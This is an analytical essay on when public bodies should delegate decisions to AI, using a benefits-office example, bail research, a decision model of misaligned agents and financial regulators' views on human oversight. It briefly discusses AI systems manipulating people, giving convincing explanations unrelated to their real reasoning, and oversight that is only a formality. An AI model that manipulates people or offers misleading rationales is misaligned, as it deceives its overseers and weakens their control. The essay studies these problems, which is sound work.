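A law that reserves a decision for a person helps claimants only if that person decides reasonably well. Professionals are often inconsistent and slow, and sometimes biased. If an AI system would make fewer mistakes, insisting on a human decision harms the people who receive the worse decisions.

### How much professionals disagree

In 1974, researchers gave 50 American federal judges the same 20 files on convicted defendants and asked what sentence they would impose. For one extortionist, the answers ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

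Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation *noise* in their 2021 book of that name. They describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same risks independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, so what a customer paid depended heavily on which underwriter set the price.

The benefits office probably has the same problem, since its caseworkers choose which claims to check partly by hunch. A scoring tool would give two identical claims the same score, whoever was on duty. (An LLM does not automatically have this advantage, because its answer can change with the wording of the question.)

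Unlike noise, which scatters decisions in all directions, bias shifts them in one direction. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams and Kolter, 2021) modelled how 50 judges decided whether defendants must pay money to stay out of jail before trial. All 50 were more likely to require payment from Black defendants than from white defendants with the same estimated chance of missing court. The judges may have had information that was missing from the data, but it could explain the pattern only if it differed consistently by race.

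A biased tool can do more damage than a biased judge because it handles every case, but it is also easier to correct. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that when a court overturns one official's decision, thousands of other officials carry on as before, and even that official may not change. If a court orders an agency to fix an algorithm, the correction applies to every later case.

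### The bail study and its critics

*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites a review from 2000 of 136 studies that compared human and statistical predictions about health and behaviour. The statistical predictions were on average 10% more accurate. People did better in a few of the studies, and in the three about reoffending, people and statistical methods were about equally accurate.

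The best-known case for delegating to machines is a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. American judges must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm to make that prediction and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. In one simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In the New York data, "crime" mainly meant failing to return to court.

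A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows whether the people whom judges jailed would have missed theirs if released. The researchers got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers treat those ten as jailed. They know how the remaining 80 behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did.

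Later research makes the result look less decisive. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence and find that comparisons between AI and judges give mixed results. A reanalysis of the same bail data found that the conclusion depends on assumptions about policy preferences. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is very bad may prefer a different decision-maker from someone who mostly wants defendants to turn up in court.

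The tools that courts use are also weaker than the algorithm in the study. Most are simple formulas based on factors such as age and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such tools for pretrial decisions. In pairs where one defendant went on to miss court or reoffend and the other did not, the tools gave the first a higher risk score 64–73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

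Algorithms can discriminate too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) dealt with the same problem of missing outcomes and found that a bail algorithm that did not use race still recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who posed the same risk.

Real courts have gained little of the predicted benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and report that judges often override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so a ban on overrides would also have prevented some good decisions.

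The benefits office would face the same problem of missing outcomes. It learns whether a claim was fraudulent only by investigating it. If caseworkers investigated only the claims that the tool flagged, they would never find the frauds it missed, and the tool would look better than it was. The office could avoid this by investigating 200 randomly chosen unflagged claims each month, after paying them so that no claimant has to wait.

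### A model of when to delegate

Accuracy is only one reason to delegate or not. People hire financial advisers who charge more than the client would like, because the advice is worth the fee. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply this reasoning to AI. They call the person who might delegate the *principal* and the AI system the *agent*, and describe them with six symbols:

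- *π* is the principal's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and *P* is the agent's.
- *u* is how much the principal values each outcome, and *V* is how much the agent values it.
- *μ*<sub>self</sub> is the mix of decisions the principal would face if she kept the job, and *μ*<sub>delegate</sub> is the mix the agent would face.

The agent is more *accurate* if *P* is closer to the truth than *π*. It is *misaligned* to the extent that *V* differs from *u*. Its *reach* is the range of options it can get at, which is why the two mixes may differ. The principal should delegate if:

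**average *u* from the agent's choices in *μ*<sub>delegate</sub> ≥ average *u* from her own choices in *μ*<sub>self</sub>**

She works out both averages with her own beliefs and values. (Herrmann and colleagues use a score that subtracts gains from losses. It effectively counts a missed gain twice, so plain averages are a better guide.)

One of the paper's examples shows how the three factors combine. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 euros, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gives her (−5 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 2 euros on average, so she always opens it.

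Bob knows more than Alice, because he first learns one amount that is not in the box. If he learns that it does not contain 8, the remaining amounts average −1 and he should leave it shut. But half the time, Bob privately gains 4 euros by opening the box, so he opens it whatever he has learned. The other half of the time, opening it privately costs him 3 euros, so he opens it only if he has learned that it does not contain −5.

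| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 euros |
| Bob, if he wanted only what Alice wants | 2.33 euros |
| Bob, with his own interests | 1.92 euros |
| Bob, with his own interests and a box worth 1 euro more in every case | 2.58 euros |

Bob's knowledge is worth 33 cents to Alice, but his private interests cost her about 41 cents, so she should decide for herself. If Bob can get access to a better box, however, she should delegate to him even though his interests have not changed. An agent's extra options can also be a reason not to delegate. For example, an AI system that can manipulate people has options its principal lacks, and she may not want it to use them.

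The same calculation applies to the benefits office. Suppose caseworkers now check 500 claims a month, stop 40 frauds and delay 460 honest claimants. Stopping a fraud saves 900 euros, and the managers value a delay at 100 euros. The supplier delivers the tool with the lower cut-off. That cut-off makes sense only if a delay costs less than about 78 euros, so it doesn't reflect the managers' values.

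| Who chooses the claims to check | Monthly benefit if a delay costs 100 euros | Monthly benefit if a delay costs 200 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | −10,000 euros | −56,000 euros |
| Tool with the supplier's lower cut-off | 40,000 euros | −46,000 euros |
| Tool with the high cut-off | 50,000 euros | 10,000 euros |

If a delay costs 100 euros, the tool's accuracy easily makes up for the supplier's different values. If a delay costs 200 euros, the supplier's version still does better than the caseworkers, but the office would do better to check nobody. A tool can therefore look good compared with current practice even when the tool and current practice are both harmful.

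Herrmann and colleagues also prove that delegating *every* decision requires far more than delegating one kind. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, she must have what they call *total trust* in it. This means that, for every quantity, if she learns that the agent expects it to be at least *t*, she must also expect it to be at least *t*. If their values might differ, she must agree with the agent's preferences between options once she learns what it believes and wants. Alice could not say this of Bob, and the managers could not say it of any LLM, so the result supports delegating task by task.

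### Where the model fits real systems badly

The model assumes that the agent has consistent beliefs and values and chooses whatever it expects to be best. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this rarely holds for real AI systems, which may have circular preferences or behave differently in different contexts. If an LLM changes its answer when someone adds "not" to the question, it is unclear which *V* the managers should compare with their own. The researchers argue that if universal delegation is hard to justify for a perfectly rational agent, it must be harder to justify for an erratic one. This is plausible, but it does not help an office calculate whether to delegate one task to an erratic system.

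The principal also needs probabilities for what the agent believes and wants, and for the decisions the agent will face. The office can estimate the scoring tool's accuracy from past claims. It knows much less about what an LLM would do with an unusual case, and fraudsters may change their behaviour once they discover what the tool flags. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error which tasks to delegate, but they accept that this works less well as the stakes rise.

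The model's most serious gap for governance is that it has only one principal with one *u*. At the benefits office, claimants, taxpayers and caseworkers disagree about how bad a delay is. The office can use the model to decide what to do only after somebody has settled that dispute.

### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

Administrative law deals with this dispute by controlling who decides and how. Caputo's 2025 paper on delegating AI governance compares AI systems to government agencies. An agency usually knows more about its subject than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it may begin to pursue its own aims. Legislatures and courts have still found ways to use agencies without fully understanding their work.

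His example of an AI company setting a threshold for full safety evaluations shows how these methods could apply to AI. The details of the example are invented.

1. *The company gives the system a limited task and a guiding principle.* "Keep the public safe" would leave almost everything to the system. A better instruction would be to trigger a full evaluation for any model that might help an untrained person make a biological weapon, while keeping unnecessary evaluations below one in five.
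2. *The system does the research and proposes a threshold.* It might recommend evaluating every model that scores above 40% on a certain biology test.
3. *The system gives its reasons.* It explains what it considered and why it rejected 30% and 50%. American courts require agencies to give their true reasons, and do not accept a justification that the agency thought of later.
4. *Outsiders comment.* A biologist might object that the test leaves out laboratory skills, and the system would have to respond.
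5. *An accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal.* She needs to know what would change at 30% or 50%, or she has little basis for a decision.
6. *Reviewers check the process.* They may be unable to repeat the science, but they can check that the system considered the evidence and answered the biologist.

Caputo's proposal to reserve critical risk thresholds for people also has a parallel in American administrative law, where courts expect Congress to give an agency very explicit authority before it decides a question of major importance. He suggests similar treatment for autonomous weapons. The threshold for evaluating a model is easier to delegate than most, because setting it too low only means the company runs some extra tests. A threshold for releasing the model is harder to delegate, because it would determine how much danger the public must bear.

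The third step is the weakest because an LLM can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its proposal. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check this by examining what happens inside AI systems, which nobody can do with an official's mind. These methods are immature, so for now the reviewer should test the proposal itself, for example by changing the evidence and seeing whether the threshold moves.

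### Using AI to examine decisions

Official procedures can also become so long that they obscure the decision they were meant to make visible. In his 2026 article, Caputo describes how the US environmental agency took three years to change one number in a limit on fine-particle air pollution. The agency received 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation that few voters or members of Congress could have read.

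Caputo argues that AI could help courts, legislators and the public examine such decisions. A legislator's assistant could ask which assumptions the agency's conclusion depends on, and what would happen if the agency valued future harms differently. At the benefits office, a claimant could ask what the managers would do if they valued a delay at 300 euros. At that value they would not use the tool at either cut-off, so she would know to argue about how much a delay should count.

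An office that runs the assistant could make it emphasise the benefits of the office's policy. Caputo would therefore require the assistant to present the strongest alternatives, and would let independent reviewers check a sample of its answers. Publishing the office's figures would also help, because a tenants' association could then use a different AI system to question them.

Caputo proposes three legal changes for the AI systems that agencies use themselves. Each agency would keep a file on how it tested and monitors a system. If an update significantly changed the system's results, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. Courts would trust the technical side of a decision more readily if the agency had audited the system properly. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if audits become more expensive as fast as the systems become more complex, because the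 audits would then only add paperwork.

### Values laundering

Caputo thinks AI suits high-volume decisions that apply fairly definite criteria, such as many benefits claims. For technical rules, it can make the evidence easier to check. But he argues that choices between competing values need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable. Presenting an AI system's output as settling such a choice risks *values laundering*, hiding a disputed value judgement behind an appearance of technical neutrality.

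If the benefits office uses the lower cut-off, it has decided that about six honest claimants may wait for each fraud it stops. Announcing that its software has identified "the optimal cut-off" makes this decision sound like a discovery about fraud. A claimant who is told that the software chose the cut-off may think there is nothing to dispute, and the managers can blame the software if she complains.

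People can launder values without AI, and Caputo notes that critics have accused scientific advisers of doing so. As a remedy, he proposes that agencies state in the official record which value choices a system contains and who made them. The office could publish the six-to-one ratio and the names of the managers who approved it.

His claim about democratic approval is most convincing as a claim about who must authorise a choice. If parliament fixed the ratio and an AI system kept the cut-off within it, voters would still know what the choice was and who had made it.

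### Who should do what at the benefits office

The office can use both approaches to divide up the work:

| Task | Who should do it | Why | Do the two approaches agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the legal provisions and rival readings | AI system, with a lawyer adopting a reading | The lawyer can check the sources, and the office must defend the reading | Yes |
| Estimate each claim's chance of fraud | AI tool | It is more accurate and consistent than hunches, if random checks confirm this | Yes |
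| Put a value on delay and choose the cut-off | Managers, within any limits set by parliament | The choice sets claimants' interests against taxpayers' | No. The decision model would let an AI system choose if it expected better results |
| Decide whether to use earnings and address data | Managers or legislators, after hearing claimants | Informed people disagree about whether it is fair | No, for the same reason |
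| Apply the cut-off | AI tool, if a law authorises it | The managers have already made the value choice | Yes |
| Clear flagged claims that are honest | AI system | Claimants get their money sooner | Yes |
| Refuse a claim as fraudulent | Caseworker, with evidence gathered by AI | A mistake could cost someone her home | Partly. Both could allow AI to refuse claims, but administrative law would also require reasons and review |
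| Explain a refusal | AI system drafts, caseworker checks it against the file | The claimant needs the real reasons in order to appeal | Partly. In the decision model, reasons matter only if the principal values them or their effects |
| Approve updates to the tool | Managers, after new tests | An update can change who waits | Yes |

Clearing honest claims may be the best opportunity for delegation. At the high cut-off, 400 honest claimants wait three weeks each. If each of these delays costs 100 euros, the total is 40,000 euros. Suppose an AI system could compare payslips with bank records and clear 350 of the claims within a day. If a one-day delay costs 5 euros, the total falls to 6,750 euros. Even if the system also wrongly cleared ten frauds, at a combined cost of 9,000 euros, the total would be only 15,750 euros. Because caseworkers would still decide all refusals, the system's mistakes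 would cost the office money but would not deprive anyone of support.

The two approaches differ most clearly over the cut-off. Suppose the managers fear newspaper stories about fraud and always set it too low, while an AI system could work out more accurately what claimants and taxpayers would accept. Under the decision model, it is better to let the system choose. Caputo would still want people with a democratic mandate to approve the choice. Someone could try to reconcile the two approaches by including "a person we can remove made this decision" as a benefit in *u*, but the model does not determine how much weight it should get.

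Keeping the choice of cut-off with the managers meets Caputo's requirement and hardly slows the office down, because one choice governs about 120,000 claims a year. The managers can also get a recommendation from the AI system and publish their reasons if they reject it. The requirement would cause much more delay if a person had to approve every score.

Administrative law can also permit delegation that would be a mistake under the decision model. Parliament could authorise a tool, and the office could consult claimants, publish its reasons and pass every review, even though the tool chose claims less accurately than caseworkers did. To compare the two, the office could use the tool to score every claim for six months, act on the scores for one claim in ten, chosen at random, and leave the rest to caseworkers. Random checks of paid claims in both groups would show how much fraud each method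 missed.

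## When human approval is only a formality

At the benefits office, a caseworker would decide every refusal, using evidence that an AI system gathered. This would protect claimants only if she did more than sign whatever the system recommended.

### How the decision moves to the machine

Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim from Maria, a cleaner. The decision could pass from the caseworker to the system in six steps:

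1. *The system selects the facts.* Its summary reports that Maria's March payslip shows twice the income she declared. It omits a letter from her employer explaining that the payslip covers two months.
2. *It frames the options.* The screen offers "refuse" and "refuse and investigate past claims", but not "ask the claimant to explain".
3. *It recommends one.* The box beside "refuse" already has a tick in it.
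4. *The caseworker has little time.* She must finish 40 files that day, which leaves about 12 minutes for each.
5. *She has stopped expecting mistakes.* The last 60 recommendations looked right, so she reads the summary and skips the documents.
6. *Disagreeing takes effort and agreeing takes none.* To pay Maria, she must write a justification and get her supervisor's approval. To refuse, she clicks once.

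The caseworker has the legal power to pay Maria throughout. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this a rubber-stamp process, in which the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. The first two steps are the hardest to notice, because even a careful caseworker could weigh everything on her screen and reach the wrong answer. An LLM that gives one reading of an ambiguous rule and omits the others has the same effect.

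The last three steps depend on how the office organises its work. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that time pressure, productivity targets and repeated exposure to helpful outputs make it rational for staff to rely on a system. If this is right, telling caseworkers to be more careful will achieve little while the targets stay the same.

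### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an example from Volvo Cars, which Victor, Tivesten and colleagues described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track, then arranged for the car not to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of the 76 hit it. Those who crashed generally had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the obstacle, but expected the car to deal with it.

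Expertise helps, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
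| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school use the term *cognitive surrender* for when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

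Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did about 25 percentage points better than people without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points worse when they were wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them how they were doing. These participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but those answers still made them less accurate.

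These puzzles are quite unlike a caseworker's files, and the participants had little at stake. But the bat-and-ball answer is easier to check than Maria's payslip, because anyone can check it in a few seconds without having to find a letter.

Surrendering to the chatbot may have been reasonable. If it is right with probability *r*, access to it raises average accuracy when 25*r* > 15(1 − *r*), which means when *r* is above 37.5%. A person who follows a mostly reliable system may therefore do better than she would alone. But an organisation that relies on her approval to catch the system's errors gets very little protection.

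In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), Spatola studied how this reliance develops by comparing three kinds of chatbot help with reasoning problems: instructions for solving them, answers alone, or both. People who received direct answers came to rely on the chatbot more. In a second experiment, the chatbot later gave wrong guidance on new problems, and people who had relied on its answers did worse as a result. They missed even obvious errors, according to his 2026 article.

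In a two-week trial at a benefits office, the version of the tool that gave direct answers would probably look best. Staff would finish more files, and the office could easily miss the damage to their attention, which would appear only when the tool made a mistake.

### When explanations help

Many organisations hope that reviewers will catch more errors if the AI system explains its recommendations. The Stanford paper *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which Spatola cites, found that explanations help only under certain conditions. Across its five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

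Explanations reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted only when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being correct. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation does not help if using it takes as much effort as doing the task.

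An explanation such as "declared income is inconsistent with the evidence" would therefore help Maria little. A link that opened her payslip beside her employer's letter would help her much more, because the caseworker could see the problem in seconds. But a system that had overlooked the letter would not link to it.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report that bad predictions tend to make experts perform worse than they would without AI. In one experiment, about 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worrying hospital patients' conditions were. Marking the data that influenced a prediction did not reliably protect them from misleading predictions. The maze studies suggest a reason. People can check a path through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit, but a nurse who sees which readings influenced a prediction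 still has to work out whether the patient is in danger.

### Why fewer errors can mean less checking

A more accurate system gives a reviewer less reason to check it. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the cost to the caseworker of a proper check, and *b* what she gains by catching an error. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth her while only when:

**e × b > c, or b > c / e**

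Suppose checking a recommendation takes a reviewer effort worth 5 euros to her. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, checking is worthwhile for her only if she gains more than 100 euros from each error she catches. If only 0.5% are wrong, she needs to gain more than 1,000 euros per error, but in most offices she would receive only thanks.

Suppose a wrongful refusal does 3,000 euros' worth of harm to a claimant. At an error rate of 0.5%, the checks cost 1,000 euros for each error found, so they are still well worth making, even though the caseworker has almost no personal incentive left to make them.

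Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this problem and recommends systems whose weaknesses people can predict. Under the formula, checking every case at an error rate of 0.1% would cost 5,000 euros for each error found, more than the harm it prevents. But if all the errors concerned people with irregular earnings, who made up a tenth of the cases, the office could check only those and find each error for 500 euros. A system with predictable errors can therefore be better than one with slightly fewer errors that could occur anywhere.

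### Green on oversight rules and Elish on blame

If reviewers often fail to catch errors, a law that requires human review may make matters worse. Ben Green (a different Green from the one who wrote about moral deskilling) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies:

1. Governments permit the use of algorithms in sensitive decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
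2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones.
3. Human oversight therefore does not correct the algorithms' flaws.
4. But it reassures the public and lets agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff.
5. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed systems that governments might otherwise have to fix or abandon.

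At the benefits office, a manager might answer a complaint about the system by pointing out that a caseworker approves every refusal. This could end the discussion before anyone asks how often caseworkers disagree with the system.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve these justifications. This would slow the adoption of useful systems, and an agency might design its test to make the oversight look effective, but without the requirement nobody has to test the reviewers.

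The second premise is the easiest to challenge, because people oversee some systems better than others. But the proposal does not depend on that premise being true everywhere. An office where oversight works should be able to demonstrate that it does.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in automated systems, such as reviewers, to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", even if they had little control over what happened.

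One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and much of the blame later fell on them. Maria's caseworker is in a similar position, since she approved the refusal based on a summary that somebody else had designed.

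The crumple zone argument does not excuse every reviewer. A caseworker who had an hour to spare but never opened the file would deserve some blame. But if she had only 12 minutes and no sign that a letter existed, punishing her would be unfair and would not fix the summary. The managers who set her workload and chose the system could have prevented the error, so the law should hold them accountable too.

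### Evidence that reviewers can catch errors

A natural experiment in child protection shows that human review can work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

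Besides the score, the staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score conflicted with what they already knew. They also had experience of making these decisions. Maria's caseworker would be in a much weaker position if she saw only the system's summary.

People can also overrule a system too readily, as most of the judges in the American bail research did. The child protection study refutes the claim that reviewers always defer to machines. It measured whether staff responded to wrong scores, and did not show that their decisions were better overall.

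Airlines have had decades to learn from similar problems. The Straits Times notes that they train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand sometimes to keep up their skills. If human review fails in an office that gives its reviewers neither training nor practice, this shows only that review fails without that investment.

### What financial regulators would rely on instead

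*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, expressed doubts about human review in 2026. They considered overall accountability more important than having people review individual outputs, and thought a bank should make someone responsible for the whole process in which it uses AI.

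AI agents can carry out long sequences of actions without further instructions. In *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". In an earlier speech, quoted in Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, she was still asking where, and to what degree, a human should be in the loop. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called her position a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

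A caseworker with more time could read Maria's file, but no reviewer could keep up with thousands of trades a second. Agents at different banks might also all sell at the same time in response to the same event, and a reviewer at one bank would see only that bank's trades. Breeden therefore raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails that would limit or stop trading, and described simulations to find out which designs make agents behave like a herd.

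The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participating firms also wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. At a meeting recorded in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one expert suggested monitoring a system's components in real time, because errors in its outputs may become hard to detect. Others warned that an emergency switch could itself cause harm, for instance by blocking payments across the financial system.

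The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, observed that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. It recommended some preventive limits, which for a bank could include prohibiting certain actions, requiring two people to approve large transactions, and stopping agents from using payment systems directly. The FSB accepted that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but held that firms and individuals remain accountable.

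The final version, published in October, gave people a larger role. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warned that agents do not reason like humans.

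The regulators' approach therefore reduces the number of human decisions but makes each one more important. Someone must choose the transaction size that requires approval or the fall in prices that stops trading, and both choices set a risk tolerance. The approach works well for harms that a bank can measure quickly, such as losses. It works less well in Maria's case, because a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one in the office's statistics until she appeals.

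Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of 105 firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. These firms do not represent the whole sector, but for many of them a reviewer who approves as a formality is a more immediate danger than an agent with no reviewer.

### How to tell whether a reviewer is deciding

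The FSB's draft describes oversight as meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An office could use four tests to check whether its reviewers have enough of each.

**The reviewer can see rival options.** A colleague could ask Maria's caseworker, before she signs, for the best argument for paying. If she cannot give one, or the screen never offered payment as an option, the system has made more of the decision than the office intended. The caseworker also needs access to the original documents, since a summary may have left out the evidence for paying.

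**The caseworker has the time and competence to choose between them.** The office's computers record how long each file stays open. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and she approves 100 refusals in 200 minutes, she has not checked them all properly. A long time is weaker evidence that she did, because a file can stay open while she does something else.

**She sometimes overrules the system.** How often she should do so depends on how often it is wrong. If 5% of its refusals are wrong and she catches every error, the chance of no overrides in 100 refusals is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. A record of no overrides would be strong evidence that she is missing errors. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is about 61%, and the same record would be normal. The office therefore needs a separate estimate of the error rate, which it could get by having someone else decide a random sample of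 cases without seeing the recommendations. She may also be rejecting good advice, so a high override rate is not reassuring by itself.

**The caseworker can explain the decision without citing the AI.** "The system rated the claim as high-risk" fails this test. "Maria's March payslip shows twice the income she declared, and she couldn't explain the difference" passes, provided that somebody asked Maria to explain it. A caseworker could also pass by paraphrasing the system's summary, so a supervisor should ask what evidence would have changed her mind, or what a document outside the summary contains. California's requirement that a person corroborate some dismissals with evidence has a similar purpose.

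A reviewer could pass three of these four tests and fail the other. For example, an experienced caseworker with plenty of time might overrule the system on small matters but never see the option of asking a claimant to explain.

### What better review costs

The office could make caseworkers decide before they see the system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others with 199 people. One of the others made people wait for the AI's answer, and the other showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations alone did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective ones.

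Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower overall, but it would slow down an office where caseworkers currently read only the summary.

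If the system recommends 100 refusals a month and each takes 20 minutes to decide properly, the work would take about 33 hours, less than one caseworker's working week. That seems a reasonable use of time when a mistake could leave someone without her home. Doing the same for all 10,000 claims would take more than 3,300 hours, so the office should do it only for refusals. To reduce stubbornness, it could send every case where the caseworker and the system disagree to a second caseworker, without telling him which answer was the system's.

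Planting errors is another way to keep reviewers alert. Airport security systems show screeners false images of weapons in luggage for this reason. Suppose 0.5% of the office's recommendations are wrong, and managers add five fictional claims with mistakes to every 100 real ones. The share of errors rises to about 5%, and the reward a caseworker needs for checking falls from 1,000 euros to about 95. Managers would also learn what share of the planted errors she catches. However, preparing believable claims takes work, and staff may resent the test or learn to recognise the fakes. The planted errors must also include omissions like Maria's missing letter, or the office will measure only how well caseworkers spot contradictions in a summary.

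A simpler measure is to make agreement as much work as disagreement. The caseworker would write two sentences of reasons whether she refused or paid, and no box would be ticked in advance. At three minutes a case, 100 refusals a month would take an extra five hours. But people soon start pasting the same two sentences, so a supervisor would have to read some of them. The FSB's draft suggests rewarding the quality of oversight decisions, which would give caseworkers a reason to write something better.

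Having caseworkers decide some claims without AI would slow the loss of skill that worries Vallor, but those claimants would wait longer and would not benefit from the system when it is more accurate than the caseworker.

If the office lacks the resources for any of this, it would do better to admit that the system decides. It would then need a law that authorises automated refusals, and would have to tell claimants that no person had considered their cases. Maria would at least know to send the letter again and ask for someone to read it. Caseworkers could spend their time on fast appeals instead of approving the system's decisions.
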